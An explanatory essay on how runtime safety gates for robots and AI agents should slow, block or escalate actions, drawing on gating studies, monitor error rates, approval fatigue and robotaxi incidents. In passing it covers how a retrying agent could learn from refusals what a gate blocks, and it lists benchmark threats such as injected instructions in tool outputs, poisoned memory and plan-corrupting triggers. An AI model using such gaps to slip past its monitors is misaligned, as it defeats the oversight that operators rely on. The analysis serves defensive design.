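Halving the robot's speed from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s more than halves its stopping distance. But it also doubles the time each trip takes, which gives people twice as long to step in front of the robot. If people step out at a steady rate and are equally likely to appear at any distance ahead, the expected number of collisions per trip is proportional to the stopping distance multiplied by the trip time. Under these assumptions, halving the speed reduces expected collisions per trip by only 17%, because the longer trip cancels most of the gain from the shorter stopping distance.

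The bigger benefit is gentler collisions. None can happen at more than 0.5 m/s, so the maximum impact energy is a quarter of what it was. Slowing the robot therefore postpones part of the harm and makes part of it milder. If the robot slows down only when someone is nearby, it also avoids most of the extra exposure.

Slowing a software command rarely reduces the harm it does. Deleting a database over an hour destroys the same data as deleting it instantly, unless someone interrupts the process.

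### When waiting reveals something

Suppose an operations agent has to restart 400 servers, and a faulty update makes each one fail five minutes after it restarts. If the agent restarts ten servers every two minutes, it will have restarted 30 by the time the first ones fail. If it waits six minutes after each batch and checks the servers before continuing, it will have restarted only ten. The agent or its safety layer can stop when a check fails, so no person has to notice the problem. With these waits, restarting all 400 servers takes about four hours instead of 80 minutes.

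Pausing between batches helps only because the agent checks the servers before continuing. If it waited six minutes each time but never checked them, it would eventually install the faulty update on every server.

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a harm of size L, and waiting would reveal the danger with probability q. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × p × L > cost of waiting.

If an action has a 1% chance of wasting 10,000 minutes, and a wait has a 50% chance of revealing the problem, the wait saves 50 minutes on average. Waiting ten minutes is worthwhile, but waiting two hours isn't. If nothing new could turn up during the wait, even a short delay is a waste.

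Information can also go out of date during a delay. A list of idle servers may be correct when a person approves a shutdown but wrong half an hour later, when some of them are handling customer requests again. A layer that delays an action should therefore recheck the conditions just before the action runs.

### A robot that slows down at the right moment

*TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing of a slowdown matters. A simulated robot had to use its camera to follow a person described to it in words. In the main test, similar-looking people were also walking around.

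The researchers first trained the robot with PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the insulin experiment. Its success rate rose from 41.38% to 43.99%, but the share of episodes ending in a collision also rose, from 11.01% to 13.78%. The robot had become more persistent, so it sometimes collided when it would previously have lost track of the person.

Changing the training didn't solve the problem. A single run with double the collision penalty, a lower learning rate and more training had a collision rate of 21%, compared with 14% before. An adjustable (Lagrangian) penalty did worse still, with average success rates of 12–13% and collision rates of 27–29%. The researchers tried only two settings for how fast that penalty changed, so more tuning might improve the results.

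They then left the trained policy alone and added a gate outside it. About ten times a second, a small neural network uses 84 inputs to estimate the risk of a collision. They include the position and size of the people in view, how clearly the robot can tell its target from the others, and the movement it is about to make. If the risk score is below 0.868, the robot carries out the movement unchanged. If it is 0.868 or higher, the gate makes these changes:

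- It multiplies the forward speed by 0.25.
- It multiplies the sideways speed by 0.6.
- It leaves turning and reversing unchanged.

The gate would reduce a proposed movement of 0.8 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s sideways to 0.2 m/s forward and 0.12 m/s sideways. It doesn't slow a retreat, because backing away from someone is safe without slowing down. The robot can also keep turning to face the person, which lets it gather more information before it speeds up again. The threshold of 0.868 corresponded to about an 11% chance of a collision, not 87%, when the researchers converted the scores into probabilities.

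They tested the system on 1,380 episodes for each of five separately trained robots. They also tried four other ways of slowing the robot. The last column of the table gives collisions per success, to show how much harm came with a given amount of completed work.

| Method | Steps slowed | Success | Collisions | Collisions per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | 43.99% | 13.78% | 31 |
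| TRACE | 1.6% | 46.02% | 9.83% | 21 |
| Slight slowdown all the time | 100% | 43.39% | 13.67% | 32 |
| Slowdown at random moments | 1.6% | 43.96% | 13.67% | 31 |
| Slowdown 37 steps late | 0.8% | 43.65% | 14.00% | 32 |
| Strong slowdown all the time | 100% | 6.54% | 6.01% | 92 |

TRACE cut collisions by about four percentage points and raised success by two, although it changed fewer than 2% of the robot's steps. In one episode, the robot without the gate collided at step 25. With the gate, it slowed down on 52 of 300 steps and stayed at least 0.68 metres from the person.

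The random slowdown is the clearest comparison because it reduced speed by the same amount as the gate and about as often. It had almost no effect. The slight constant slowdown is a weaker test because it spread the gate's small total reduction over every step, lowering speed by only about 1%, which is unlikely to prevent many collisions. The late slowdown came about four seconds after the warning and happened half as often as the gate's, perhaps partly because some robots had already collided by then.

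The strong constant slowdown applied TRACE's full reduction at every step. It had the lowest collision rate, but the robot could no longer keep up with the person, and there were almost as many collisions as successes. In the later software version used for this test, the robot without a gate had a 13.59% collision rate and a 43.48% success rate. The constant slowdown therefore had about three times as many collisions per success as no gate.

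A simpler rule slowed the robot when the person seemed very close, and did so about as often as TRACE. It cut collisions by only 0.68 points, which could be chance. Distance alone evidently didn't identify the dangerous moments well. TRACE also took into account whom the robot was following and how it was about to move.

The main result held up when Lyu and colleagues ran the robots with and without the gate at the same time to rule out drift in the simulator. The gate reduced collisions by 3.77 points, while pairs of identical robots without the gate differed by 0.29 points on average. On 281 episodes they hadn't used to train the risk network, collisions fell by 4.13 points but success hardly changed, so the evidence for fewer collisions is better than the evidence for more success.

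The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.85, where the gate would act slightly more often, the collision rate was 12.97%, and at 0.88, where it would act slightly less often, it was 12.09%. Both rates are better than with no gate, but most of the improvement seen at 0.868 disappears. Repeating the test at 0.868 gave similar results each time, so luck in a single test doesn't explain the difference. It's hard to see why such a small change matters so much, and a designer couldn't rely on finding an equally good threshold for another robot.

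All of this was simulated in episodes of limited length, so a collision that the gate postponed past the end of an episode would count as prevented. The robot also received data from the simulator on where the people were and which one to follow. When the researchers replaced this data with the output of an ordinary image-recognition system, the gate seemed at first to reduce collisions by about one point. In a second test, with both versions running at the same time, the reduction was 0.22 points, no more than the difference between identical robots.

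The improvement also did not reappear when the robot received ambiguous instructions and had to work out whom to follow. The researchers trained a separate gate for this task, which at first seemed to cut collisions by 0.59 points. When they repeated the comparison with both versions running at the same time, the difference was 0.06 points.

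## What happens after an action is refused?

Refusing an action doesn't remove the need that led to it, so the safety of a block depends on what happens next. If a gate refuses the operations agent's command to restart ten servers, those servers still need restarting. The run may end there, the agent may try something else, or the refusal may leave the system in a dangerous state.

The earlier threshold for refusing an action, the wasted time c divided by the size L of the harm, left this out. If f is the expected harm from whatever follows the refusal, the threshold rises to

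(c + f)/L.

With one wasted minute and a harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes, the old threshold was 0.01%. Suppose the refused command was one step of a database migration, and stopping there has a 2% chance of corrupting data that takes 1,000 minutes to repair. Then f is 20 minutes, and adding it to the wasted minute raises the threshold to 0.21%. A command with a 0.1% risk is above the old threshold but below the new one, so the gate should let it run.

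### When the run ends

Ending a run keeps the agent from issuing further commands, but does nothing about the state it leaves behind. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study how an organisation can predict the effect of a new gate from recordings of its agent. They count a stopped run as a failure that keeps any harm already done and adds no more, an assumption they didn't test. In one set of 1,000 recorded runs, they predicted that a stopping gate would leave 3.9% of runs harmful and would end 372 of them before any harm. If a share s of those 372 caused trouble later, perhaps because a half-finished change broke something overnight, the harmful share would be

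3.9% + 37.2% × s,

which reaches 10% when s is only about 16%. A live test of the same gate found harm in 3.0% of runs, but it also stopped counting when the run ended. Stop functions in agent frameworks do not always halt work already under way, either.

An agent can also end a run itself. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 scenarios with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with ordinary instructions sent the money to the first one. An agent with permission to quit recognised the problem but sent the money anyway. A third agent, explicitly told to quit if it lacked the information to act safely, stopped and asked which address to use.

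Those explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mere permission to quit raised safety by 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Scenarios quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
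| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models quit less often, gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. The average loss in helpfulness is therefore near zero partly because it includes models that rarely quit. Still, Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three-quarters of its tasks and lost hardly any helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

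The test was poor at detecting needless quitting because every scenario had an ambiguous instruction and a hidden risk. An agent that quit all 144 immediately would get full marks for safety. Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, also simulated the tools and gave the scores, including a grade for helpfulness that isn't a count of finished tasks. The study is good evidence that many agents act when they should ask, but weaker evidence that quitting reduces helpfulness only slightly in ordinary work. The agent also decides when to quit, so this approach is advice rather than enforcement.

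### When the agent tries something else

With a retry gate, the agent doesn't have to abandon the task after a refusal. The robot in *LEASH* found a safe route around a laptop after a refusal, but another agent might respond with a different harmful action. Zhao and colleagues measured how often that happens with an agent in a command-line sandbox, an isolated environment where it types commands. A second model scored each command for risk, and the researchers counted harm when the agent carried out a command that broke the sandbox's written policy.

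The effects of two retry gates were estimated from 7,200 runs recorded with no gate. Each gate would refuse commands above a limit and allow two retries. The looser gate would have refused at least one command in 14% of the runs, and the stricter gate in 41%.

Recordings without refusals can't show what an agent would do after one, however many recordings there are. A gate with a limit of 0.94 would refuse the third command in the paper's made-up run of four, which have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The first two commands would be the same with or without the gate. But in the recording, the agent wrote its fourth command after seeing the result of the third. If it had received a refusal instead, it might have tried something safer, reworded the same command or given up.

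The recordings alone can only put bounds on the share of harmful runs. If the agent always gave up after a refusal, about 24% of runs would be harmful under the looser gate and 10% under the stricter one. If it broke the policy whenever a refusal left it another step, the figures would be about 35% and 45%. The stricter gate's 45% is higher than the 34.5% with no gate, so a gate that allows retries could in principle turn harmless runs into harmful ones.

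To narrow these ranges, the researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before every command that scored above a low level. They restored the state saved just before each gate's first refusal, gave the agent the refusal and let it continue. This took 1,032 reruns for the looser gate and 2,929 for the stricter one. They finalized their predictions before looking at the results of live tests with the gates switched on.

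| Share of runs with harm | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Prediction if each refusal ended the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Prediction from the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Both gates reduced harm, but by less than a designer would expect by assuming that every refusal ends the run. The looser gate achieved a little over half the expected reduction and the stricter gate about three-quarters. The reruns imply that, after a refusal, about 24% of the runs under the looser gate and 14% under the stricter one did harm they hadn't already done.

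The difference was large enough to reverse a decision. Under a rule set in advance, the researchers would approve a gate only if they could be confident that at most 25% of runs would be harmful and at least 37% would complete the task. If they had assumed that a refusal ends the run and taken the estimates at face value, they would have approved the looser gate and rejected the stricter one, whose predicted completion rate was 33.4%. The reruns and the live tests both supported approving the stricter gate and rejecting the looser one. Retrying increased both harm and completed work, and with retries the agent completed at least 39% of tasks under the stricter gate (a 95% lower bound).

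Retries undid more of the benefit in a simulated airline booking system, where the agent broke the airline's written rules in 51.2% of runs without a gate, 46.2% with a stopping gate and 49.8% with a retry gate. Letting the agent retry therefore lost almost three-quarters of the stopping gate's reduction in violations.

None of these agents was trying to evade oversight, and all came from one family of open-weight models. An agent that wanted to get a harmful command past the gate could learn from each refusal what the gate blocks. Even an honest agent may behave differently if it knows about a gate. When Zhao and colleagues announced a stopping gate in the agent's instructions, the share of runs that ended early rose by seven percentage points.

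### Does a better refusal help?

A gate can give the agent a reason for the refusal so that the agent can try something safer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested this in *OSGuard* with an agent that operates a desktop computer. They took 40 tasks that the agent could already complete and built 45 versions of them, each with an added trap. In one version, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser now also contains other history that the agent should keep.

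A second model checked each action. If it blocked one, it returned a short explanation, and the agent could propose up to two alternatives. If the second model rejected those too, the run ended.

| Result | Without the guardrail | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 62.2% (28 of 45) | 62.2% (28 of 45) |
| Completed the task unsafely | 37.8% (17 of 45) | 33.3% (15 of 45) |
| Ended after failed retries | Not applicable | 4.4% (2 of 45) |

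The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one. It also halted one unsafe run and one that had previously succeeded. These numbers are too small to show whether feedback helps, and most of the unsafe runs probably got through because the guardrail didn't recognise the danger, so the agent received no refusal or explanation. On single actions from the altered tasks, the best guardrail's accuracy score, which weights its three possible verdicts equally, was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.80 across all the single-action tests.

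*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) goes beyond feedback. When its guardrail detects a danger, a second agent tries to remove the cause so that the main agent can finish the harmless part of its work. For example, if a tool's output contains a malicious instruction, the second agent deletes the instruction before the main agent can read it. The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks that combined a harmless job with a dangerous one, such as putting a book on a table and then pouring water onto a television. A "safe completion" meant doing only the harmless job.

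| Source of the danger | Safe completion, no guardrail | Plain blocking | Blocking with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction from the user | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned memory | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden trigger that corrupts the plan | 0% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Accidental choice of an unsafe action | 42.2% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Unsafe action already carried out | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Malicious instruction in a tool's output | 45.2% | 8.9% | 100% |

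Plain blocking prevented the dangerous action in every case except the table's fifth row, but it nearly always prevented the harmless job too. When the danger came from an accidental choice, blocking reduced safe completions from 42.2% to zero. The block seems to have ended the task, since the guardrail averaged one check per task when the user gave a malicious instruction, compared with 11 with recovery on. The table therefore mostly compares recovery with a block that ends the task, rather than one that lets the agent try again.

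SafeHarness, a rival system, is closer to a bare retry gate. When the danger arises in the plan or the choice of action, it tells the main agent only that it has blocked the action, and the agent has to work out what to do next. SafeHarness safely completed 3.0% of the tasks with a corrupted plan and 11.1% of those with an accidental choice. It also differs from S³ in other ways, so the lack of recovery may not explain the whole gap.

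The near-perfect recovery scores need some discounting, because Xiao and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and concede that some of their guardrail's safety rules closely matched the benchmark's dangers. A company's servers would produce failures that nobody had written a rule for. The fifth row is the most informative because it doesn't depend on how the block handles the remaining work. Plain blocking detected the danger every time but never helped, since the water was already on the appliance. The recovery agent switched the appliance off and removed the water.

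### When stopping leaves danger behind

Robots had a version of this problem long before language-model agents did. A robot that moves through a crowd predicts where each person will be and rejects any path that might lead to a collision. In a dense crowd, it may reject every path and stand still. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. A safe path usually exists, as *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out, but the robot's method rules it out.

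One cause is that predictions get vaguer the further ahead they reach. Suppose three people stand in a corridor 4 metres wide, and the robot needs a gap of 0.8 metres. If it treats the 0.3 metres on either side of each person as occupied, they take up at most 1.8 metres and leave 2.2 free. If that margin grows to 0.6 metres for a prediction one second ahead, they take up 3.6 metres and leave only 0.4. The robot then refuses to move, although the people are very unlikely to spread out so as to block the whole corridor. (The numbers are invented.)

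Better predictions of each person's path may not be enough to keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work arguing that a robot with perfect knowledge of everyone's path would still freeze if it ignored cooperation. People step aside for someone walking towards them, and a robot that assumes they won't may never find a gap. The problem also appears before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes one study in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots didn't freeze until 0.55. The paper counts a self-driving car that creeps across a junction as a milder case of the same problem.

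A robot that stops in a corridor is mostly a nuisance, but one that stops in traffic can be dangerous. Moving can be worse, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over out of traffic. Cruise later said that an outside review had found the distance to be about 20 feet (6 metres).

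According to the recall report, the car moved a second time because its software chose between staying put and pulling over after a collision, partly based on where the impact had occurred. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that an engineering consultancy found the software had also misjudged where the woman was and where the car itself was.

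The system interrupted what it was doing and then carried out a fallback action, as it would after a refusal, although strictly speaking no gate had refused an action here. Pulling over is often the right fallback, but in this case the initial stop was safer. The choice of fallback also depended on the car's understanding of the crash, which was wrong. Cruise updated the software and reported that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

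Waymo's robotaxis had nearly the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Associated Press' *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve.

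Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and suspended the service that evening. It adds that the outage hit mobile networks, which may have slowed communication with the cars, although Waymo's explanation focuses on the backlog. Axios warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles.

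Waiting for a person can work well for one car but fail for a thousand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 people each answer one request a minute, and each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help after two hours of driving. About eight requests arrive each minute, which the team handles easily. If a power cut makes each car ask after 20 minutes of driving, 50 requests a minute arrive at first. The queue then grows until 600 cars are stopped and only 400 are moving, and each stopped car waits half an hour for an answer. Adding staff would shorten the queue, but people who answer requests all day may start approving them without checking them.

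Frozen cars can also block each other, as Bryant Walker Smith observed of some of the robotaxis in a post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports. The company also announced a software update to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", whereas Cruise had made its cars more likely to stay still after a collision.

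### Design the fallback first

Advocates of blocking can accept this evidence. They reply that the failures come from poor fallback actions, so engineers should design and test the fallback before deciding what to refuse. Simplex designs, which have verified backup controllers, already work this way.

For the operations agent, this would mean choosing a fallback for each kind of command. The table gives some examples.

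| Refused command | Fallback action | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the next ten servers | Leave them running | Whether the service works with only some servers restarted |
| Run the next step of a database migration | Undo the steps so far | Whether undoing works from every step |
| Renew a security certificate that expires tonight | Call an engineer | Whether someone answers before it expires |
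| Delete old backups from a full disk | Keep them and add storage | Whether the new storage is ready before the disk fills up |

Only the first fallback is to do nothing. In the other cases, a gate that simply refused the command would leave a change half finished or a problem that gets worse with time.

Engineers could test these choices with the saved-state method. They could restore a copy of the system at each step of a recorded task, refuse the next command and check where the system ends up. This would show whether the fallback works halfway through a migration, without risking real data. The results may slightly underestimate harm, because in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, the live agent did harm more often than the reruns predicted, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points.

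Some fallbacks are hard to test because the situations that call for them are rare. Cruise estimated that its fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its review of old driving data and simulations took about three weeks, partly because comparable situations were uncommon, and began only after the accident, when Cruise knew what to look for. Waymo's fallback would have been easier to test if someone had thought to test the whole fleet. A simulation in which every car asked for help within the same hour could have exposed the backlog, which a trial with one car at one dark junction would probably have missed.

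## How wrong the risk score can be, and what false alarms cost

Even with a well-tested fallback, most of a safety layer's refusals may be needless. Suppose the operations agent runs 10,000 commands, 10 of which would do harm, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful commands and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

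The cause is the base rate, the share of all commands that are harmful. Harmless commands outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 here, so even a 1% error rate on them produces most of the alarms. If a share r of commands is harmful, and the monitor flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, then

chance that a flagged command is harmful = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Catching all ten harmful commands would raise this chance from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

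An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If the harm would waste 10,000 minutes, a roughly 8% chance of it is an expected loss of about 830 minutes, far more than most refusals waste.

### When to allow, slow or block

The earlier comparison of expected losses gives a cut-off for each response. Allowing an action has an expected loss of pL, where p is the probability of harm and L is its size. Slowing it has an expected loss of c_s + αpL, where c_s is the loss from slowing the action and α is the share of the expected harm that remains. Blocking it has an expected loss of c_b.

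Slowing is better than allowing once p exceeds c_s/((1 − α)L). Blocking is better than slowing once p exceeds (c_b − c_s)/(αL).

Suppose a harmful action loses 10,000 minutes, slowing an action takes 1 minute and halves the expected harm, and blocking it loses 20 minutes. The layer should then slow an action when its probability of harm is above 0.02% and block it when that probability is above 0.38%.

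| Probability of harm | Loss if allowed | Loss if slowed | Loss if blocked | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.5 | 20 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | Slow |
| 1% | 100 | 51 | 20 | Block |

Slowing an action can be the best choice only if c_s is below (1 − α)c_b, which is 10 minutes in this example. Otherwise the layer should allow actions whose probability of harm is below c_b/L and block the rest.

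These cut-offs assume that p is known and that nothing goes wrong after a block. Any harm that follows a block would raise the cut-off for blocking. An extra 20 minutes of loss, for example, would raise it from 0.38% to 0.78%.

The base rate also determines how the safety layer should respond to an alarm. The table shows results for the same monitor, which catches 90% of harmful commands and flags 1% of harmless ones.

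| Harmful commands | Chance that a flagged command is harmful | Best response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | Block |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | Block |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | Slow |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | Allow |

A company that copies another's monitor and settings may therefore get the wrong response, even if the monitor works equally well in both places.

Being able to slow an action can also reduce the expected loss when the layer underestimates the risk. Suppose the true risk is 1% but the layer estimates 0.1%. A layer that can slow the action would do so, with an expected loss of 51 minutes, while one that can only allow or block would allow it, with an expected loss of 100 minutes. This option doesn't help when the layer overestimates the risk. If the true risk is 0.1% and the estimate is 1%, both layers block the action and lose 20 minutes.

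### Turning a score into a probability

The cut-offs work only if the score is calibrated, meaning that harm occurs as often as the score implies. Of 1,000 commands with a calibrated score of 2%, about 20 would do harm. Many scores rank actions sensibly without being calibrated. In *TRACE*, a score of 0.868 corresponded to an 11% chance of a collision.

A designer can calibrate such a score by checking what happened after past commands. The table shows invented results for the operations agent.

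| Score | Commands checked | Harmful | Harm rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 40,000 | 2 | 0.005% | Allow |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | Slow |
| Above 0.8 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | Block |

This is difficult because harms are rare. Three harms in 500 commands are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the designer can't tell from this evidence whether to slow or block the top group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's risk is below 0.02%, the designer would need about 15,000 commands without a single harm.

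*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) tested calibration on a company's purchasing records. A simulated agent learned from about 201,000 cases which step usually came next, and used that step's past frequency as its estimated chance of being right. A step counted as right if it matched the next recorded step; the test did not measure harm. On about 50,000 later cases, the estimates were within 3.4 percentage points of the agent's actual accuracy on average. This is accurate enough to separate reliable steps from doubtful ones, but an error of 3.4 points is about nine times the 0.38% cut-off for blocking.

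Even a large set of records can include too few examples of some kinds of decision to estimate their risk reliably. When Pal and Bhattacharya grouped decisions using details such as the value of the order, 12.5% fell into groups of fewer than 1,000. On average, a harm with a probability of 0.1% would appear less than once in each of those groups. So besides using the estimated probability, their gate sends a decision to a person if there are too few records, if the next step is too unpredictable, or if too much money is at stake.

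They also give a cost formula, which is the extra cost of each decision sent to a person plus a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. If a person takes 5 minutes longer than the agent to decide and the penalty for a mistake is 100 minutes, sending the decision to a person is worthwhile when the agent's chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. This is the same kind of cut-off as c_b/L, and it also assumes that the safer option never fails.

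A risk score can be useful before anyone has calibrated it. PROBGUARD, a monitor by Wang, Wei and their colleagues, can limit the error in its estimates if it has enough recordings. Driving required a prohibitive number, and the researchers used only 30 per scenario. In simulation, the monitor still warned of traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In one collision scenario, a stricter threshold extended the warning from 12.57 to 38.66 seconds.

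If a score only ranks actions, a designer can set the limit by the number of alarms, for example by blocking the riskiest 0.5% of commands. DreamGuard similarly set its limits by the share of safe runs that would trigger an alarm. But a designer can't tell from a ranking whether those blocks do more good than harm, because the riskiest 0.5% might include mostly disastrous commands on one day and only harmless ones on another.

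### When the work changes

Calibration holds only for the kind of work it was measured on. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tested a safety layer for agents that run commands, send emails and edit files. The layer included a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text. When the layer used the classifier on every type of action, it flagged 14 harmless actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. Its training text looked quite different from an agent's commands, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether an action was an attack.

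The test also shows how expensive the last few catches can be:

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier skipped for seven types of action | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Classifier used on everything | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

If these rates held for the operations agent's 10,000 commands, the stricter setting would wrongly block about 3,600 of them and would stop one extra harmful command in roughly every nine batches of that size. However, 50 harmless actions are too few to show that the default setting rarely raises false alarms, since the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%. Fokou also added rules after earlier tests revealed gaps, so the system may do worse against new attacks.

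The error rates of Claude Code's classifier depend heavily on the workload. In Anthropic's tests, it had a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. Among the actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the rest. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't claim that Anthropic's figures are wrong. Real work probably contains fewer ambiguous requests than these tasks did, but a team that often gives vague instructions should expect higher error rates than Anthropic's averages.

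One response is to leave a margin for risks that the score can't capture. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose allowing an action only if

observed capacity ≥ estimated unobserved risk + safety margin.

Observed capacity is an estimate, based on the available evidence, of how well the agent can act correctly. The unobserved risk is the sum of three estimates:

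- Drift measures how far the agent's recent behaviour has moved from its normal pattern.
- Bias measures whether the system treats some groups of people systematically differently.
- The "reality gap" covers actions that look harmless alone but not in sequence. A transfer of $4,800 is normal, for example, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to avoid a reporting limit.

Suppose an agent's capacity is 0.8, the three risks are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.1. The action can go ahead, because 0.8 is more than 0.45. If drift rises to 0.6, the right-hand side becomes 0.85 and the layer refuses the same action. (The numbers are invented.)

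Drift can set in quickly. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation by Rath in which agents' performance began to decline after a median of 73 interactions. If the operations agent drifted that soon, a score calibrated on the start of its task could be out of date before it finished its 200 commands.

The paper calls its rule a design principle, not a theorem, and leaves measuring its performance to future work. Adding the three estimates makes sense only if they are on the same scale as each other and the agent's capacity, and putting them on that scale is a separate calibration problem. The underlying idea is easier to apply to the cut-offs above. If the estimated risk is 0.1% but could plausibly be five times as high, the layer can treat it as 0.5% and block the action instead of slowing it, though this causes more false alarms.

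### What a false alarm costs

The error rates that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's two-pass classifier allow a rough estimate of the trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful actions. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. The quick first pass alone would raise about 850 false alarms and miss 0.7 harmful actions on average. With the slower second pass, the classifier would raise 40 false alarms and miss 1.7 harmful actions. The second pass therefore avoids about 810 false alarms at the expense of missing one more harmful action on average.

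If each false alarm wasted one minute, that trade would be worthwhile only if a harmful action wasted less than about 780 minutes. The quick pass alone would look better if the harmful action were deleting a production database.

Besides forcing retries, frequent false alarms would leave a lot of unattended work unfinished, because Claude Code has a limit of twenty refusals in a session. With the quick pass alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average, slightly more than the operations agent takes to complete one task. With both passes, it would take about 5,000 actions.

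Better estimates of harm wouldn't remove all the misses. Anthropic found that in most of those it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

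### When people stop reading the alarms

Sending every doubtful action to a person works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic built auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. At the time, users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

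A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

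| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89.0% (937 of 1,053) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

This is the company's study of its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about, so real users may be more careful. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain part of the decline. But a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to attribute to the test setting alone. Many real users have also reduced the number of requests they see, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests entirely.

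Waiting for approval is a form of slowing, so these figures affect the choice between slowing and blocking. If reviewers stop 13.6% of harmful commands, α is 0.864. With the earlier costs of 1 minute for slowing and 20 for blocking, asking a person is the best response for risks between 0.07% and 0.22%. If frequent requests tire reviewers so much that they stop only 5%, the two cut-offs meet at 0.2%, and asking is never better than allowing or blocking the command.

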